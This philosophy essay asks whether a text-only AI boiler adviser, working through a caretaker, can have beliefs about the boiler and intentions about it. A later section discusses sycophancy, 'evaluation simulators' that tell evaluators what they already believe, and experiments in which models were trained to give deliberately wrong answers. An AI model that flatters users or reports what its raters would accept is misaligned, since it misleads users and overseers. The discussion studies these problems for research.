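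If the answers are in good English and show knowledge of the world, Davidson accepts that they can't be an accident and that thought must have produced them. But the thought may not be the object's own. A programmer who understood English could have connected the words with things and left the object to connect words only with one another. The interrogator would then be right to find the answers meaningful, but the object wouldn't mean anything by them. To find out whether it does, he needs to know how its words depend on events that he can observe too, and a screen doesn't show him that. Davidson thinks a machine can be judged from the outside, but that Turing's test doesn't let the interrogator observe enough to do so.

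Davidson would therefore bring the object into the open and let the interrogator watch it deal with things they can both perceive. Even this might not be enough, because he thinks meaning also requires a history. He imagines someone who has never met a dog but has met *cogs*, which look exactly like dogs but aren't dogs. When this person sees his first dog and says "That's a dog", he is mistaken, because his word "dog" applies to cogs. A computer with a camera and a suitable program might also say "That's a dog" at the right moments without meaning dog by it. We can usually assume that a person learned the word from dogs, but not that a computer did.

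The requirement is strict. In the next essay in the same book, Davidson imagines that lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and happens to produce an exact physical copy of him. The copy seems to recognise his friends and answer questions in English, but Davidson says it has no thoughts, because it has no past. He also says nobody can have a thought about stars, squid or sawdust unless the thought "somehow traces back causally to appropriate samples".

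The word "somehow" matters for the adviser because its word "sawdust" does trace back to sawdust, but through people who swept it up and wrote about it. Whether that is enough depends on whether all the words in a vocabulary can be connected to things through other people, or only some can.

Mara can see more than Turing's interrogator, because she has the boiler in front of her as well as the answers. She could type "88" when the gauge reads 75. The adviser's reply would be based on the number she typed, not on the actual state of the water, which would show her that its replies depend on the boiler only to the extent that her messages do. Davidson wanted the interrogator and the object being questioned to respond to the same events, but Mara and the adviser never observe anything together.

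### Triangulation

On Davidson's account, a belief is about whatever normally causes it, but we still have to decide which cause that is. A belief that there is a cow in the field has a long line of causes, from the big bang, through the cow and the light it reflects, to the stimulation of nerve endings. In *Externalisms*, Davidson picks out the right cause by adding a second observer. Two people look at the cow, and each notices how the other reacts. Traced back from the two observers, the lines of causes meet at the cow, because the observers don't share nerve endings or rays of light. He calls this *triangulation*, after the way surveyors locate a distant point from two positions.

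The second observer also makes mistakes possible. If one observer says "cow" when looking at a fake cow and the other doesn't, the difference gives both a use for the idea of being wrong. Davidson thinks that no creature can have thoughts without having been part of such a triangle of two creatures and a shared object. He doesn't think being part of one is sufficient, because two lionesses hunting a gazelle together also watch both the gazelle and each other, and he doesn't think they have thoughts.

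Mara, the adviser and the boiler don't form a complete triangle, because the adviser is connected to the boiler only through Mara. Everything that leads Mara to type "88" is also a cause of the adviser's reply, including the hot water, the light from the gauge and the stimulation of her retina. The adviser's causal line and Mara's are the same between the boiler and Mara, so the boiler can't be the point where two separate lines meet.

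A second reporter would change this. Suppose Mara writes that the boiler gauge reads 88 and the tenant in flat 3 writes that his tap is scalding. The messages come through different people's senses, so their nearest common cause is the hot water. An adviser that compared them could locate the boiler's heat much as Davidson's observers locate the cow. Davidson might not accept this as triangulation, because Mara and the tenant do all the observing. But it solves the problem of which cause to pick, which was his reason for introducing a second observer.

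Davidson thought the cause of a response is uncertain in another way too. Even if we know that someone is responding to a table, he might be responding to its colour, shape or material. Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, calls this the *aspect problem* and considers it the real difficulty. According to Verheggen, the speakers themselves have to settle which aspect it is, by talking to each other about things around them and resolving their disagreements in a way that isn't simply up to one of them.

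The adviser can do some of this. If it says that 88 is too hot and Mara replies that this boiler always runs at 88 in January, they can work out whether "too hot" means hotter than usual or hot enough to be dangerous. But if they disagree about the reading itself, only Mara can look. The adviser can still object that 88 doesn't fit what she wrote an hour ago, or ask her to check with the tenant, so her word alone doesn't settle the question. Its position is better than that of a creature with nobody to disagree with, though not as good as Mara's.

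Verheggen also explains that Davidson didn't require a separate encounter for every word. We can learn many words from other words, as long as our history leads back "directly or indirectly" to situations in which we talked with someone about things we could both perceive. Mara might know about Napoleon or uranium this way. For every word the adviser has, its history leads back to such situations only through other people who were in them. Davidson's remark is about speakers who have been in some of these situations themselves, so it doesn't settle the adviser's case.

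### Why history and company might not matter

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, questions whether thought needs either a second speaker or a particular past. He points out that one person can discover a mistake alone. Someone thinks he sees a man standing on a hillside, walks closer, and finds only a small withered tree. He now has two views of the same scene from different positions, and he has to give up one of his beliefs.

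On Monday the adviser predicts that two turns of valve B will bring the gauge below 80, and on Tuesday Mara writes that the gauge still reads 88. If the adviser then drops its assumption that valve B feeds the radiators, it has done roughly what the man on the hillside did, although its second view comes only from Mara's report. MYCIN couldn't have done this because it made no predictions.

As for history, Ludwig says that we judge which concepts someone has by what he can do now. We acquire concepts by encountering things, but whether we have them depends on the state those encounters leave us in. He adds that Davidson's own method supports this, because an interpreter who knew everything a creature was disposed to do in its surroundings could interpret it without knowing its history. On this view, the swamp copy's lack of a past wouldn't by itself keep it from having concepts.

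Ludwig's point is persuasive for general concepts. Someone who can tell dogs from other animals and reasons about them sensibly seems to have a concept of dogs, however he got it. But nothing the adviser is disposed to do distinguishes Mara's boiler from the one at number 14. If a remembered reading is about one and not the other, that can only be because of where the reading came from. So a particular history may be necessary for thoughts about particular things even if it isn't necessary for thought in general.

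Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, makes a similar distinction. He agrees with Davidson that acting like a thinker doesn't make a machine one, but he rejects Davidson's reason. He argues that a being without the right causal connections can't think about Socrates or water, but may still be able to think about other things. His example is a brain in a vat, a living brain that a laboratory keeps supplied with artificial signals. It can still dream and do mathematics. It can also have the concept of a leg, which only requires knowing what legs do. An exact copy of Einstein's brain in such a vat would still be intelligent, even though it would fail to refer to many things.

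If this is right, the adviser's lack of senses should matter less for boilers than for water. Valves, pumps and boilers are defined mainly by what they do, and text describes that very fully. The adviser could then think that there is a boiler somewhere and that it is too hot. To think about Mara's boiler in particular, it would need the connection through Mara. Kuczynski's argument doesn't show that the adviser has any such thoughts, and he leaves open whether Turing's machine thinks. He finds it obvious that the brain in the vat thinks, because it is a living brain with dreams, but nobody can take it for granted that a language model thinks.

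### A person and a machine as a team

*AI in society* (2022) adapts Davidson's triangle to people who work with machines. Its central idea is *convergent cause*, in which each of two agents responds both to an object and to the other's response to that object. The article treats this as a matter of degree, which avoids having to decide whether a machine really has a mind. The lowest point on the scale is the *solitaire*, a being that has never observed anyone else responding to the things it responds to. Machines in teams fall between a solitaire and an agent, because people respond to what the machines do, and the machines respond to that in turn to achieve some goal.

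The adviser does half of what the triangle requires, since it takes account of Mara's response to the boiler but does not respond to the boiler independently of her. A robot vacuum cleaner does the other half, responding to the floor but not to what anyone thinks of it. If Mara pointed her phone's camera at the gauge while typing her doubts about it, the adviser could do both by responding to the needle and taking account of what she thought of it.

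The article also proposes to estimate convergence by how far a person presumes that the machine's behaviour expresses an intention. This seems a reasonable way to study how teams work, but it doesn't measure content. Mara might presume more intention behind a friendly adviser's behaviour than a curt one's, even if both had the same information about the boiler. The article presents a theory and leaves testing it to future experiments.

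### The brain in the vat

The brain in a vat looks like an extreme version of the adviser. Putnam used it in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) to argue about what words can refer to. He begins with a line in the sand that happens to look like Winston Churchill. In itself, the line is not a picture of Churchill, just as the ants' trail is not a statement about Peano.

The same goes for the thoughts of a brain that has spent its entire existence in a vat, with a computer supplying all its experience. When this brain thinks "vat", the thought may feel just like ours, but nothing connects its word to real vats. Putnam concludes that the word doesn't refer to them, but at most to something in the brain's simulated world. So if the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it is thinking something false, or nothing definite. Sceptics had used the vat to argue that we can't know anything about the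 world around us, since our experience would be the same if we were in one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* explains that Putnam's apparent refutation of this argument rests on semantic externalism. It works only for a brain that has always been in the vat, because a brain taken from a living person last night would still have a word connected to real vats.

The brain has rich experience that doesn't depend on the things it seems to show. The human-mediated adviser may have no experience at all, but what it receives does depend on a boiler, because Mara types 88 when the needle points to 88 and something else when it doesn't. The adviser's output can also affect the boiler, whereas when the brain tries to turn a handle, only a simulated handle moves. And the adviser learned the word "boiler" from text written by people who had used real ones.

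The adviser can still be temporarily in a position like that of a brain in a vat. Suppose its developers test it with an invented caretaker, whose messages come from another program. The adviser gives the same advice about valve B, but there is no valve B. Its word "boiler" still refers to boilers, for the same reason that the recently removed brain's word "vat" refers to vats, but "your boiler" refers to nothing. The adviser may have no way of telling this conversation from one with Mara, so whether it is thinking about a particular boiler can depend on facts that don't affect anything inside it.

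### How much of the world is in the text

Putnam's argument is about what makes a state refer. Experiments can address the separate question of how much a system can learn about the structure of the world from what people write. In an encouraging early result, Abdou and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models recover some of the structure of human colour perception from text alone. The places and dates found in Llama-2's activity are a similar result. Structure of this kind rules out many interpretations of what a state is about, but not all of them, just as a map with every distance right would fit a twin of the country equally well.

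Researchers later studied which parts of human knowledge text leaves out. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with ratings from four models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. The human ratings came from two large collections, the Glasgow norms and the Lancaster norms, which cover matters such as how pleasant or exciting a word is and how much people experience the thing through each sense or by acting with their hands, feet or other parts of the body. The models' ratings were most like people's on dimensions that don't involve the senses or movement, less similar on sensory dimensions, and least similar on those related to movement. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on dimensions related to vision.

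An earlier version of this work, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), concluded that language alone can supply much of what people know about emotion, for example, but gives "impoverished sensorimotor knowledge". It also suggested that a system might need only some of the human senses to form concepts like ours.

These results fit the boiler case well. The adviser has probably read thousands of descriptions of overheating boilers, but few people write down how hard they have to push a stiff handle before it moves. Still, a rating is an indirect measure. The movement questions ask how much a person experiences something by using a part of the body, and a system without a body might answer them badly but still know that people open valves by hand. The four models are also old, dating from 2023 or before.

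Newer models haven't closed every gap. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments from cognitive science with 21 models. In such experiments, people list the properties that a word brings to mind, and even for abstract nouns they mention bodily sensations, feelings and social situations. The models' lists differed from people's by a large and consistent margin. The researchers also examined Google's Gemma models with *sparse autoencoders*, which split a network's activity into many features, and found some features that correspond to the senses, inner states and social life. So a model may contain this information but not use it as people do when listing properties. The study concerns abstract words, so it doesn't show whether newer models still do badly on valves and handles.

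People born blind are a useful comparison, because they learn about colour largely from what others tell them. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim and colleagues report that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to answer "yellow" for a banana or "red" for a stop sign. But both groups reasoned about colour in similar ways, even for invented objects. They judged that two bananas or two stop signs are more likely to share a colour than two cars are, and they gave similar explanations. The blind adults had learned from talk why things have the colours they do more reliably than they had learned the individual colours.

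This shows that speech can make up for much when one sense is missing, but it is weaker evidence about a system with no senses. Davidson notes that blind people can perceive the same things as sighted people by other means. A blind caretaker could feel the heat of Mara's boiler, hear the pipes and turn the valve, and she would have spent her life among people who responded to the same things she did.

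*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the models succeed only because their training text already contains the results of people's dealings with the world, and that they exploit this grounding without having it themselves. This is surely correct about where the structure came from. But it doesn't follow that the models' states aren't about the world, since everything Mara knows about Napoleon also comes from other people's dealings with him. The critic has to explain why some of one's knowledge can be borrowed but not all of it, a question that Davidson's "somehow" left open.

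On the same account, such a system should succeed on subjects that the training text covers consistently, accurately and from many sides, such as condensing boilers of a common make. But if Mara's boiler is seventy years old and three plumbers have altered it without keeping records, the adviser will have very little to go on except what she tells it.

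## Beliefs about the world or beliefs about what people say

When Mara types "gauge says 88", the resulting state in the adviser might be about the hot water or only about her message. Both descriptions fit its advice about the valve, because the adviser learns about the water only through reports. If all its beliefs are about reports, the adviser knows a great deal about how people talk about boilers but has no beliefs about this boiler.

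### The frog and the fly

A frog shoots out its tongue when cells in its visual system respond to a small dark thing crossing its view. This response might be about a fly, as we would naturally say, or about the pattern on the frog's retina, since a fly affects the cells only through that pattern and a lead pellet can cast the same one. Content about the remote object is called *distal content*, and the difficulty of explaining how a state can have it is the *distality problem*. Davidson raised the same problem of choosing among causes about the cow, and the adviser's chain of causes is longer than the frog's because it also runs through Mara.

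Fred Dretske's answer relies on a system having several ways to detect the same object. If one state responds to gauge readings, banging pipes and scalded tenants, the obvious thing these signs have in common is hot water. A critic could say that the state means only that some sign on a list has occurred. Dretske replied that a system that learns has no fixed list, because it can always add another sign. Mara can tell the adviser tonight that this boiler whistles when it overheats, and tomorrow a whistle will lead to the same advice.

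All of these signs still reach the adviser as text, so the critic can say that the adviser's state is about text. But messages about banging pipes and messages about burned hands share no wording, so a system that groups them together needs some way of representing boilers, even if only to sort messages.

*Teleosemantics* explains content by function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, its supporters usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. Ruth Millikan applies this to the parts of an animal that use a signal. The frog's tongue and stomach kept its ancestors alive only when the signal coincided with food. So on her account, the signal is about food, and it is mistaken when a pellet causes it. A theory based only on causes has trouble explaining such mistakes, since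 pellets cause the signal just as flies do.

Karen Neander works out what an animal's state is about by asking which of its responses is the means to the other. A toad responds to a worm by responding to the worm's image on its retina, not the other way round, so for Neander the toad's state is about the worm. We can ask the same question about the adviser. Its training may have shaped it to use reports as a means of keeping track of boilers, or to keep track of boilers as a means of predicting and pleasing the people who write reports.

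Philosophers haven't settled what the state is about even in the frog's case. Jerry Fodor objected in 1990 that evolution can't determine whether the frog's state is about food or about small black things, since nearly all the small black things in its pond were food. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the many replies is convincing, although it ranks Millikan's as one of the two best. Fodor's objection concerns how to describe the object at the end of the chain, whereas the adviser's problem is whether its state is about that object at all.

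### Two alarms

A calculation shows how a system that tracks the boiler should differ from one that only counts messages. Suppose the boiler overheats on one evening in ten. Mara can check it by reading the gauge, and the tenant in flat 3 can check it by feeling his tap. Each is right nine times in ten, whether or not the boiler is overheating, and their mistakes are independent.

Before anyone writes, the odds of overheating are 1 to 9. Mara is nine times as likely to send an alarm if the boiler is overheating (0.9) as if it isn't (0.1). Her alarm therefore multiplies the odds by nine, which makes them even. If the tenant then reports a scalding tap, the odds rise ninefold again, to 9 to 1.

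Now suppose the tenant never touched his tap. Mara had pinned a notice in the hall saying that the boiler was overheating, and he passed it on. He would have sent the same message whether she was right or wrong, so his message adds no evidence and the odds stay even. If the adviser thinks it equally likely that he felt the tap or copied the notice, the chance of overheating is about 0.63.

| What the adviser has received | Chance that the boiler is overheating | Chance that another independent observer would report overheating |
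|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Mara's alarm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mara's alarm and an independent one | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Mara's alarm and a copy of it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A system that only counted alarms would give the same advice after a copied alarm as after an independent one. If the adviser becomes more worried when the tenant has felt his tap, but not when he has read the notice, it is behaving as if it tracks the boiler. This would be even clearer if it responded to the copied alarm by asking Mara to check another gauge, since the odds are even and a new reading would change them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that language models acquire their representations through text prediction and not through "truth-governed inquiry". That is true of their training, but an adviser that asks for the reading that would settle the question is inquiring,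 at least in a small way.

The last column of the table shows why this evidence isn't conclusive. Suppose a system aims only to predict what the next person will type. It should give a third alarm a probability of 0.82 after two independent alarms, but only 0.5 after a copied alarm. So a good predictor of reports also has to distinguish the two cases. It could also ask for another reading, either to improve its predictions or because heating engineers do so in the text it learned from.

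The stuck needle is a harder test because the reports no longer match the facts. An adviser that expects Mara to type "88" again tomorrow, but expects the water to be cooler, distinguishes her report from the state of the boiler. A text predictor could imitate this by writing what a sensible engineer would write. But to do so reliably, with unfamiliar faults and boilers nobody has described, it would need something inside it that distinguishes the water's temperature from the needle's reading. It is then hard to see what the imitation lacks, unless the system is an impossibly large lookup table like Block's.

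### Right answers and approved answers

The people who make and use a device can give its states a function. Dennett describes an American drinks machine that goes into a certain state when it receives a quarter. If someone moves it to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight, the same state now signals the Panamanian coin, and a quarter counts as a fake. The owners are using the machine for something different, but nothing inside it has changed. If the adviser's states were about boilers only because Mara uses it for boilers, their content would be derived in the same way. Training is a more promising source of function because it changes what is inside the system.

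Developers first train a language model to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in existing text. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model that still names Warsaw is wrong about the capital but right about what people will write. Prediction training would not correct this answer, because it compares the model's guess only with the actual text.

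Williams is also cautious about the structures that researchers find inside models. A model's activity may mirror the similarities between colours, but so does the way people use colour words, so the model may be relying only on the pattern in the words. He looks for evidence that a model uses a structure and that its success depends on the structure matching the world. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick provided some evidence of use in 2024. They found a fixed numerical change that took a model from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Applying the same change when the model was processing China or Somalia could produce "Beijing" or "Mogadishu", though in 37% of cases it had no effect. The model was evidently using a relation between countries and capitals, or at least between their names.

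Many developers add a second stage of training based on human feedback. People rank several answers to the same prompt by standards such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Developers train a separate network, the *reward model*, to predict these rankings, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that this stage can connect a model's internal states to the world.

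On their account, a state must carry information about a thing, and a process of selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information. A text-trained model can meet the first requirement through people, much as speakers borrow the names of things they have never met. (Williams doubts that words carry such information dependably, because people often talk about things that are absent, false or fictional. This is less of a problem for Mara's messages, since she usually types 88 when the gauge reads 88.)

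For the second requirement, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's immediate function, predicting tokens, from the further functions it serves by predicting them. If raters favour true answers, training strengthens the internal states that help to produce them. Getting the facts right then becomes one of the model's functions, and a false answer is a failure at that function. The model can have this function without being accurate. A prey animal often takes fright when no predator is there, because missing a real one would be worse, but its alarm is still about predators.

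Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that senses aren't enough. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to predict the recordings. This model would capture far more of the world's structure than a text model, but it too would learn only from records of other people's contact with things. On their view, a camera in Mara's cellar would give the adviser better information, but the adviser's states would be about the boiler only if training had also given them the right function.

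The argument applies fairly well to the adviser. Its training never involved Mara's boiler, but it could have learned the general function of getting things right about whatever a user describes, which here is Mara's boiler. Whether it learned that function depends on whether the raters rewarded true answers or only answers they believed.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that the model's connection to the world derives from its raters'. A frog that snaps at pellets goes hungry regardless of anyone's opinion, but a model isn't penalized for a false answer that its raters accept. A derived connection may still be enough, since a pupil who learns from a teacher's marks still learns arithmetic if the teacher marks correctly. The objection is stronger where the raters can't check the answers. They will reward "Paris" as the capital of France because they know it is,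 but if the question is whether 88 degrees is safe for an unfamiliar boiler, they may reward whatever answer sounds most like an engineer's. Cojocariu also holds that real grounding requires an organism's own experience of things, in which case no training on text could supply it.

Another objection is that the account makes content too easy to have. When Coelho Mollo and Millière restated their argument on the Brains Blog in 2026, a reader, Wojciech Kryszak, asked how their models differ from an ordinary industrial controller. People choose a heating controller's settings because they work, so its internal states also have a history of guiding successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept much of the comparison, because they say a state can have content without belonging to a mind. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what such content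 achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Such content would help settle what the adviser's beliefs are about, if it has any, but not whether it has any.

In the same post, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that complete dependence on people differs substantially from the biological case. They also suggest that a model's content may not match human concepts. The adviser might have a state that tracks something like situations in which a caretaker needs to act soon, rather than exactly tracking hot water or Mara's messages.

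### When approval and truth come apart

Developers have good evidence that training for approval can lead a model away from the facts. This is usually called *sycophancy*, and it includes agreeing with users when they are wrong. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues studied human rankings used for training and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their own views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

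In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had become too flattering and agreeable. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The model became more agreeable when developers changed its training to give more weight to what users liked, as one would expect if its function depends partly on what its trainers reward.

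A sycophantic model may still have a view of the facts. Suppose Mara writes that she's sure the boiler is fine, and the adviser agrees although the reading is 96. It may have lost track of the danger, or it may represent the danger correctly and still give the answer she wants to hear. Only in the first case would its beliefs, if it has any, have followed her opinion. Its agreement alone can't show which happened, but its answer to a second question might. If it then tells her to keep the tenants away from their hot taps, it probably hasn't lost track of the danger.

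### Reporting what is so and reporting what people would believe

In 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to train an AI system to report honestly what it knows, even about things its questioners can't observe. Friedl and colleagues state the problem mathematically. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the system itself considers most likely.

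They illustrate the difference with a football referee, who depends on his linesmen much as the adviser depends on Mara. If linesmen who are right 99% of the time make a mistake, a referee who follows them is honest but wrong. Another referee wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he overrules them when they are right. He is also honest, but his mistake comes from a false belief about his informants.

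The two alarms can show how an adviser might be dishonest. Suppose the tenant tells the adviser that he is only repeating the notice, but tells Mara on the stairs that the boiler is overheating without saying where he heard it. Mara takes this as independent confirmation and puts the chance of overheating at 0.9, while the adviser puts it at 0.5. She then notices that the radiators are barely warm and tells the adviser. If barely warm radiators are four times as likely when the boiler isn't overheating, the adviser's estimate should fall to 0.2 and Mara's to about 0.69. When she asks whether the boiler is overheating, the adviser could dishonestly say "yes" to agree with her, although its own estimate makes "probably not" the honest answer.

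Friedl and colleagues call a system that gives the second kind of answer an *evaluation simulator*, because it says whatever the person judging it would consider correct. Such a system may still know the facts, since predicting Mara's answer in unfamiliar situations requires it to keep track of what is happening in the cellar and what she has and hasn't seen of it. So a system could have beliefs about the boiler as well as about people, and still tell people only what they already think.

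Training doesn't reliably prevent this. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluators make mistakes in a pattern that a system can learn, every fully capable system will become a simulator, because copying the mistakes earns more reward than being right. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, since the system can't predict them.

Flawless evaluation during training doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the evaluators judge every training answer correctly but would make mistakes in some situations outside training. An honest system and a simulator then give the same answers throughout training, so the reward can't favour the honest one. For example, a system might learn to judge whether computer code is correct from labels that are always right. It may later meet code with faults too subtle for the engineer who wrote the labels to notice. The system could report the faults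 or say, as the engineer would have, that the code is correct, and its training doesn't determine which it will do.

This second result is an impossibility theorem showing that no method of a certain kind can guarantee honesty. It doesn't show that simulators are common. It covers only methods that favour no fully capable system over another, where a "fully capable" system chooses the best possible policy under every change of circumstances. Real systems aren't that capable, and real training may favour some systems over others. It might favour honest systems if honest reporting is easier to learn than a model of every evaluator's blind spots, or simulators if those are easier to learn.

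Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that each question is about the value of one of them. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that a model's concepts may be unlike ours, this assumption could be false, and it would be unclear what counted as an honest answer to Mara's question. The result about learnable mistakes also requires that the system's answer not change the world in ways that affect its reward. That is reasonable when the system answers "is it overheating?", but not when it advises "open valve B" and Mara judges the advice by what happens to the water. Judging by results would make it harder for plausible but wrong advice to succeed, although the judgment would still depend on Mara's reading of the gauge.

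These limits apply to training based only on behaviour, so one way round them is to look inside the system. In 2024 Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. Probes could usually recover the correct answer from the models' internal activity even when the models gave the wrong one. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can track a fact separately from the answer it gives. But the researchers trained in these errors deliberately, and a model that became sycophantic through ordinary training might not separate the two as clearly.

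Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2023 that probes for a model's beliefs failed to generalise in basic ways, such as from plain statements to negated ones. In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues tried a more flexible method, training language models to answer questions about another model's internal activity. This makes the results easier to read, but the explaining model has also been trained, so its answers may reflect what people expect it to find rather than the activity it is asked about.

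Probes face a similar difficulty, because researchers usually train them on labels that people supply. If everyone agrees that a statement is true, a probe may have found the model's representation of truth or its representation of what people accept. The two differ only where people are wrong. To test this with the boiler, someone could put an accurate thermometer in the tank, hide its readings from Mara and the adviser, and wait for evenings when the clues in her messages contradict her opinion. If the adviser's internal state then followed the thermometer and not Mara's opinion, that would be good evidence that the state was about the water.

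## Intending what only another person can do

Even if the adviser has beliefs about the water in Mara's boiler, it might be unable to intend anything about that water, because Mara reads the message and then decides for herself what to do with the valve.

### How far an action reaches

Mara opens valve B by turning her wrist. By opening the valve she cools the boiler, and by cooling the boiler she saves a tenant from scalding his hand. Turning her wrist is a *basic action*, something she doesn't do by doing anything else. Davidson argued in *Agency* (1971) that in cases like this the person performs only one action, a movement of the body, and that the longer descriptions of it just include more of its effects. Once Mara has turned her wrist, those effects follow without her doing anything more.

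According to Davidson, an event is someone's action if it is intentional under at least one description. If Mara forgets the missing radiator, opens the valve and floods flat 3, flooding the flat is her action because she opened the valve intentionally, even though she didn't flood the flat intentionally.

Anscombe described a man who, by moving his arm up and down at a pump, refills a house's supply with poisoned water and poisons the people who live there. The poison does nothing until they choose to drink the water, yet we still say that he poisoned them. So some human actions have their effects through what other people do.

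The adviser has no body to move, so sending a message is the closest it comes to a basic action. We could try to extend the description as we did for Mara, and say that the adviser sent some text, told her to open valve B, got the valve opened, and cooled the boiler. Many people will want to accept only the first two of these descriptions.

Some philosophers wouldn't accept even the first description as an action. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that for Davidson, behaviour is action only if the agent's own beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. Longin argues that no current AI system meets this standard, because its representations come from its developers. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, distinguishes whether a system can act at all from whether a given piece of its behaviour is an action. Mara's role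 bears on the second question, so we will grant that the adviser has beliefs and goals of some kind.

The phrase "in the right way" matters when a person is in the chain. Suppose Mara reads the message on the cellar stairs, trips, and knocks the burner's switch off as she falls. The adviser wanted the boiler to cool, and its message led to that, but nobody would say the adviser cooled the boiler intentionally. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) retells a similar story. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle.

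### Settling the matter

The *own-action condition*, on which people can intend only their own acts, is too strict. It fits sentences such as "I intend to open the valve", and it would be a reason to think that the system intends only to tell someone what to do. But a father can intend that his son tidy his room before supper. It would be odd to say that he intends only to speak to the boy, since he will bring it up again if the boy ignores him.

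A better reason is that one can intend only what one takes oneself to be able to settle (the *settling condition*). *How To Share An Intention* (Velleman 1997) describes intentions as the attitudes that settle questions that are up to us. My intention both causes the matter to turn out one way and represents it as turning out that way. If something isn't up to me, I have nothing to settle.

Velleman allows that "intention" can also be used more loosely, for any goal with which someone acts. He takes this distinction from Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984). A scholar can apply for a research fellowship and a visiting professorship in the same year, knowing that she can't hold both. She has two goals and leaves the choice to the institutions. She can't rationally plan to take up both posts, and she probably can't plan on either, since neither is up to her, but she can intend to try.

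By this standard, the adviser has the goal of cooling the boiler and intends to ask Mara to open valve B. Suppose it also asks the landlord to switch off the burner, although doing both would leave the tenants cold. Making both requests is reasonable if the adviser has two goals and doubts that both people will comply. It would be irrational if the adviser had settled on having both done.

Velleman thinks that one can sometimes intend what another person will do. If you will do whatever I tell you, he says, then what you do is up to me. A boss or a commanding officer can therefore form intentions about what subordinates will do. Unlike Mara, the stand-in with his card is in a similar position to these subordinates, because he makes whatever movement the adviser's reply calls for.

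### Relying on a free choice

Bratman accepted that intentions settle matters but denied that this rules out cases like Mara's. In *I Intend That We J*, he argued that I can settle a matter partly by predicting how someone else will freely respond. Roth (2014) gives a simple illustration of this idea in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*. Someone can intend to get a tan at the beach this afternoon if he can reasonably predict sunshine, even though he can't control the clouds. If I can predict your part as confidently, I can form an intention that depends on it, and my prediction doesn't make your choice less free. Velleman had directed his objection at accounts of shared intention like Bratman's, but he says in a footnote to the same article that he is convinced Bratman has refuted the objection.

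To intend an outcome, it must also depend on you, which is why Mara can be sure that the sun will rise but can't intend it. Suppose Mara opens the valve eight times in ten when the adviser asks and never otherwise. The adviser can then rely on her fairly well, and its request affects whether the valve opens. If she would open the valve eight times in ten whether or not the adviser asked, it could make the same prediction, but its request would have no effect.

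Whether eight times in ten is enough depends on how intention is related to belief. According to Holton's *Velleman on Intention*, Bratman held that people can intend something without believing that they will succeed. Still, few philosophers, according to the *Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, would say that someone with a one-in-a-million chance of winning a lottery intends to win it, however much she wants to. Velleman holds that an intention is a special kind of belief, one that helps make itself true. On Bratman's view, the adviser could intend to cool the boiler through Mara. On Velleman's, it would have to believe that the boiler will cool, and if it puts the chance at 0.8, it may intend only to try.

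Roth thinks the simple appeal to prediction fails when people act together, though he grants that Bratman's own version escapes his criticism. In one example, he wants a friend to join a protest but knows the friend would never get round to it. He suggests lunch and a film downtown, with just enough time between them for the protest. He can now predict that the friend will join in, so he can intend that they both protest. But Roth denies that this intention commits him to doing something *with* his friend. He also argues that if you will act only because I intend to, I can't rely on you to act without first predicting my own intention, which leaves me nothing to decide.

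Neither objection is much of a problem for the adviser. In the demonstration example, Roth can have an intention that depends on his friend's free choice, although the two are not acting together. The point about self-prediction applies to a partner whose intention depends on mine, but Mara only needs a message and doesn't need to know what the adviser has settled on. The adviser can predict what she would do *if* it wrote to her without first predicting that it will write.

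### Asking, advising, ordering and deceiving

How much the adviser leaves to Mara depends partly on what kind of message it sends. The adviser has no authority over Mara, who works for the landlord, so "Open valve B two turns" is not an order, even though it sounds like one. It might be a request, meaning that the adviser wants the valve open and gives her that as a reason to open it. Or it might be advice, which appeals to reasons she already has, such as not wanting a burst pipe. People can give advice without caring whether anyone takes it. For example, a solicitor can explain how to contest a will without intending the client to do so. So even a system that predicts perfectly who will follow its advice may have no intention about the result.

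In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observed that courts and ordinary speakers usually trace a harm back through natural events but stop at a free, deliberate and informed human act. If a man drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken and a breeze fans the flames into a forest fire, he has caused the fire. But if the flames are dying and a second man pours petrol on them, the second man has caused it.

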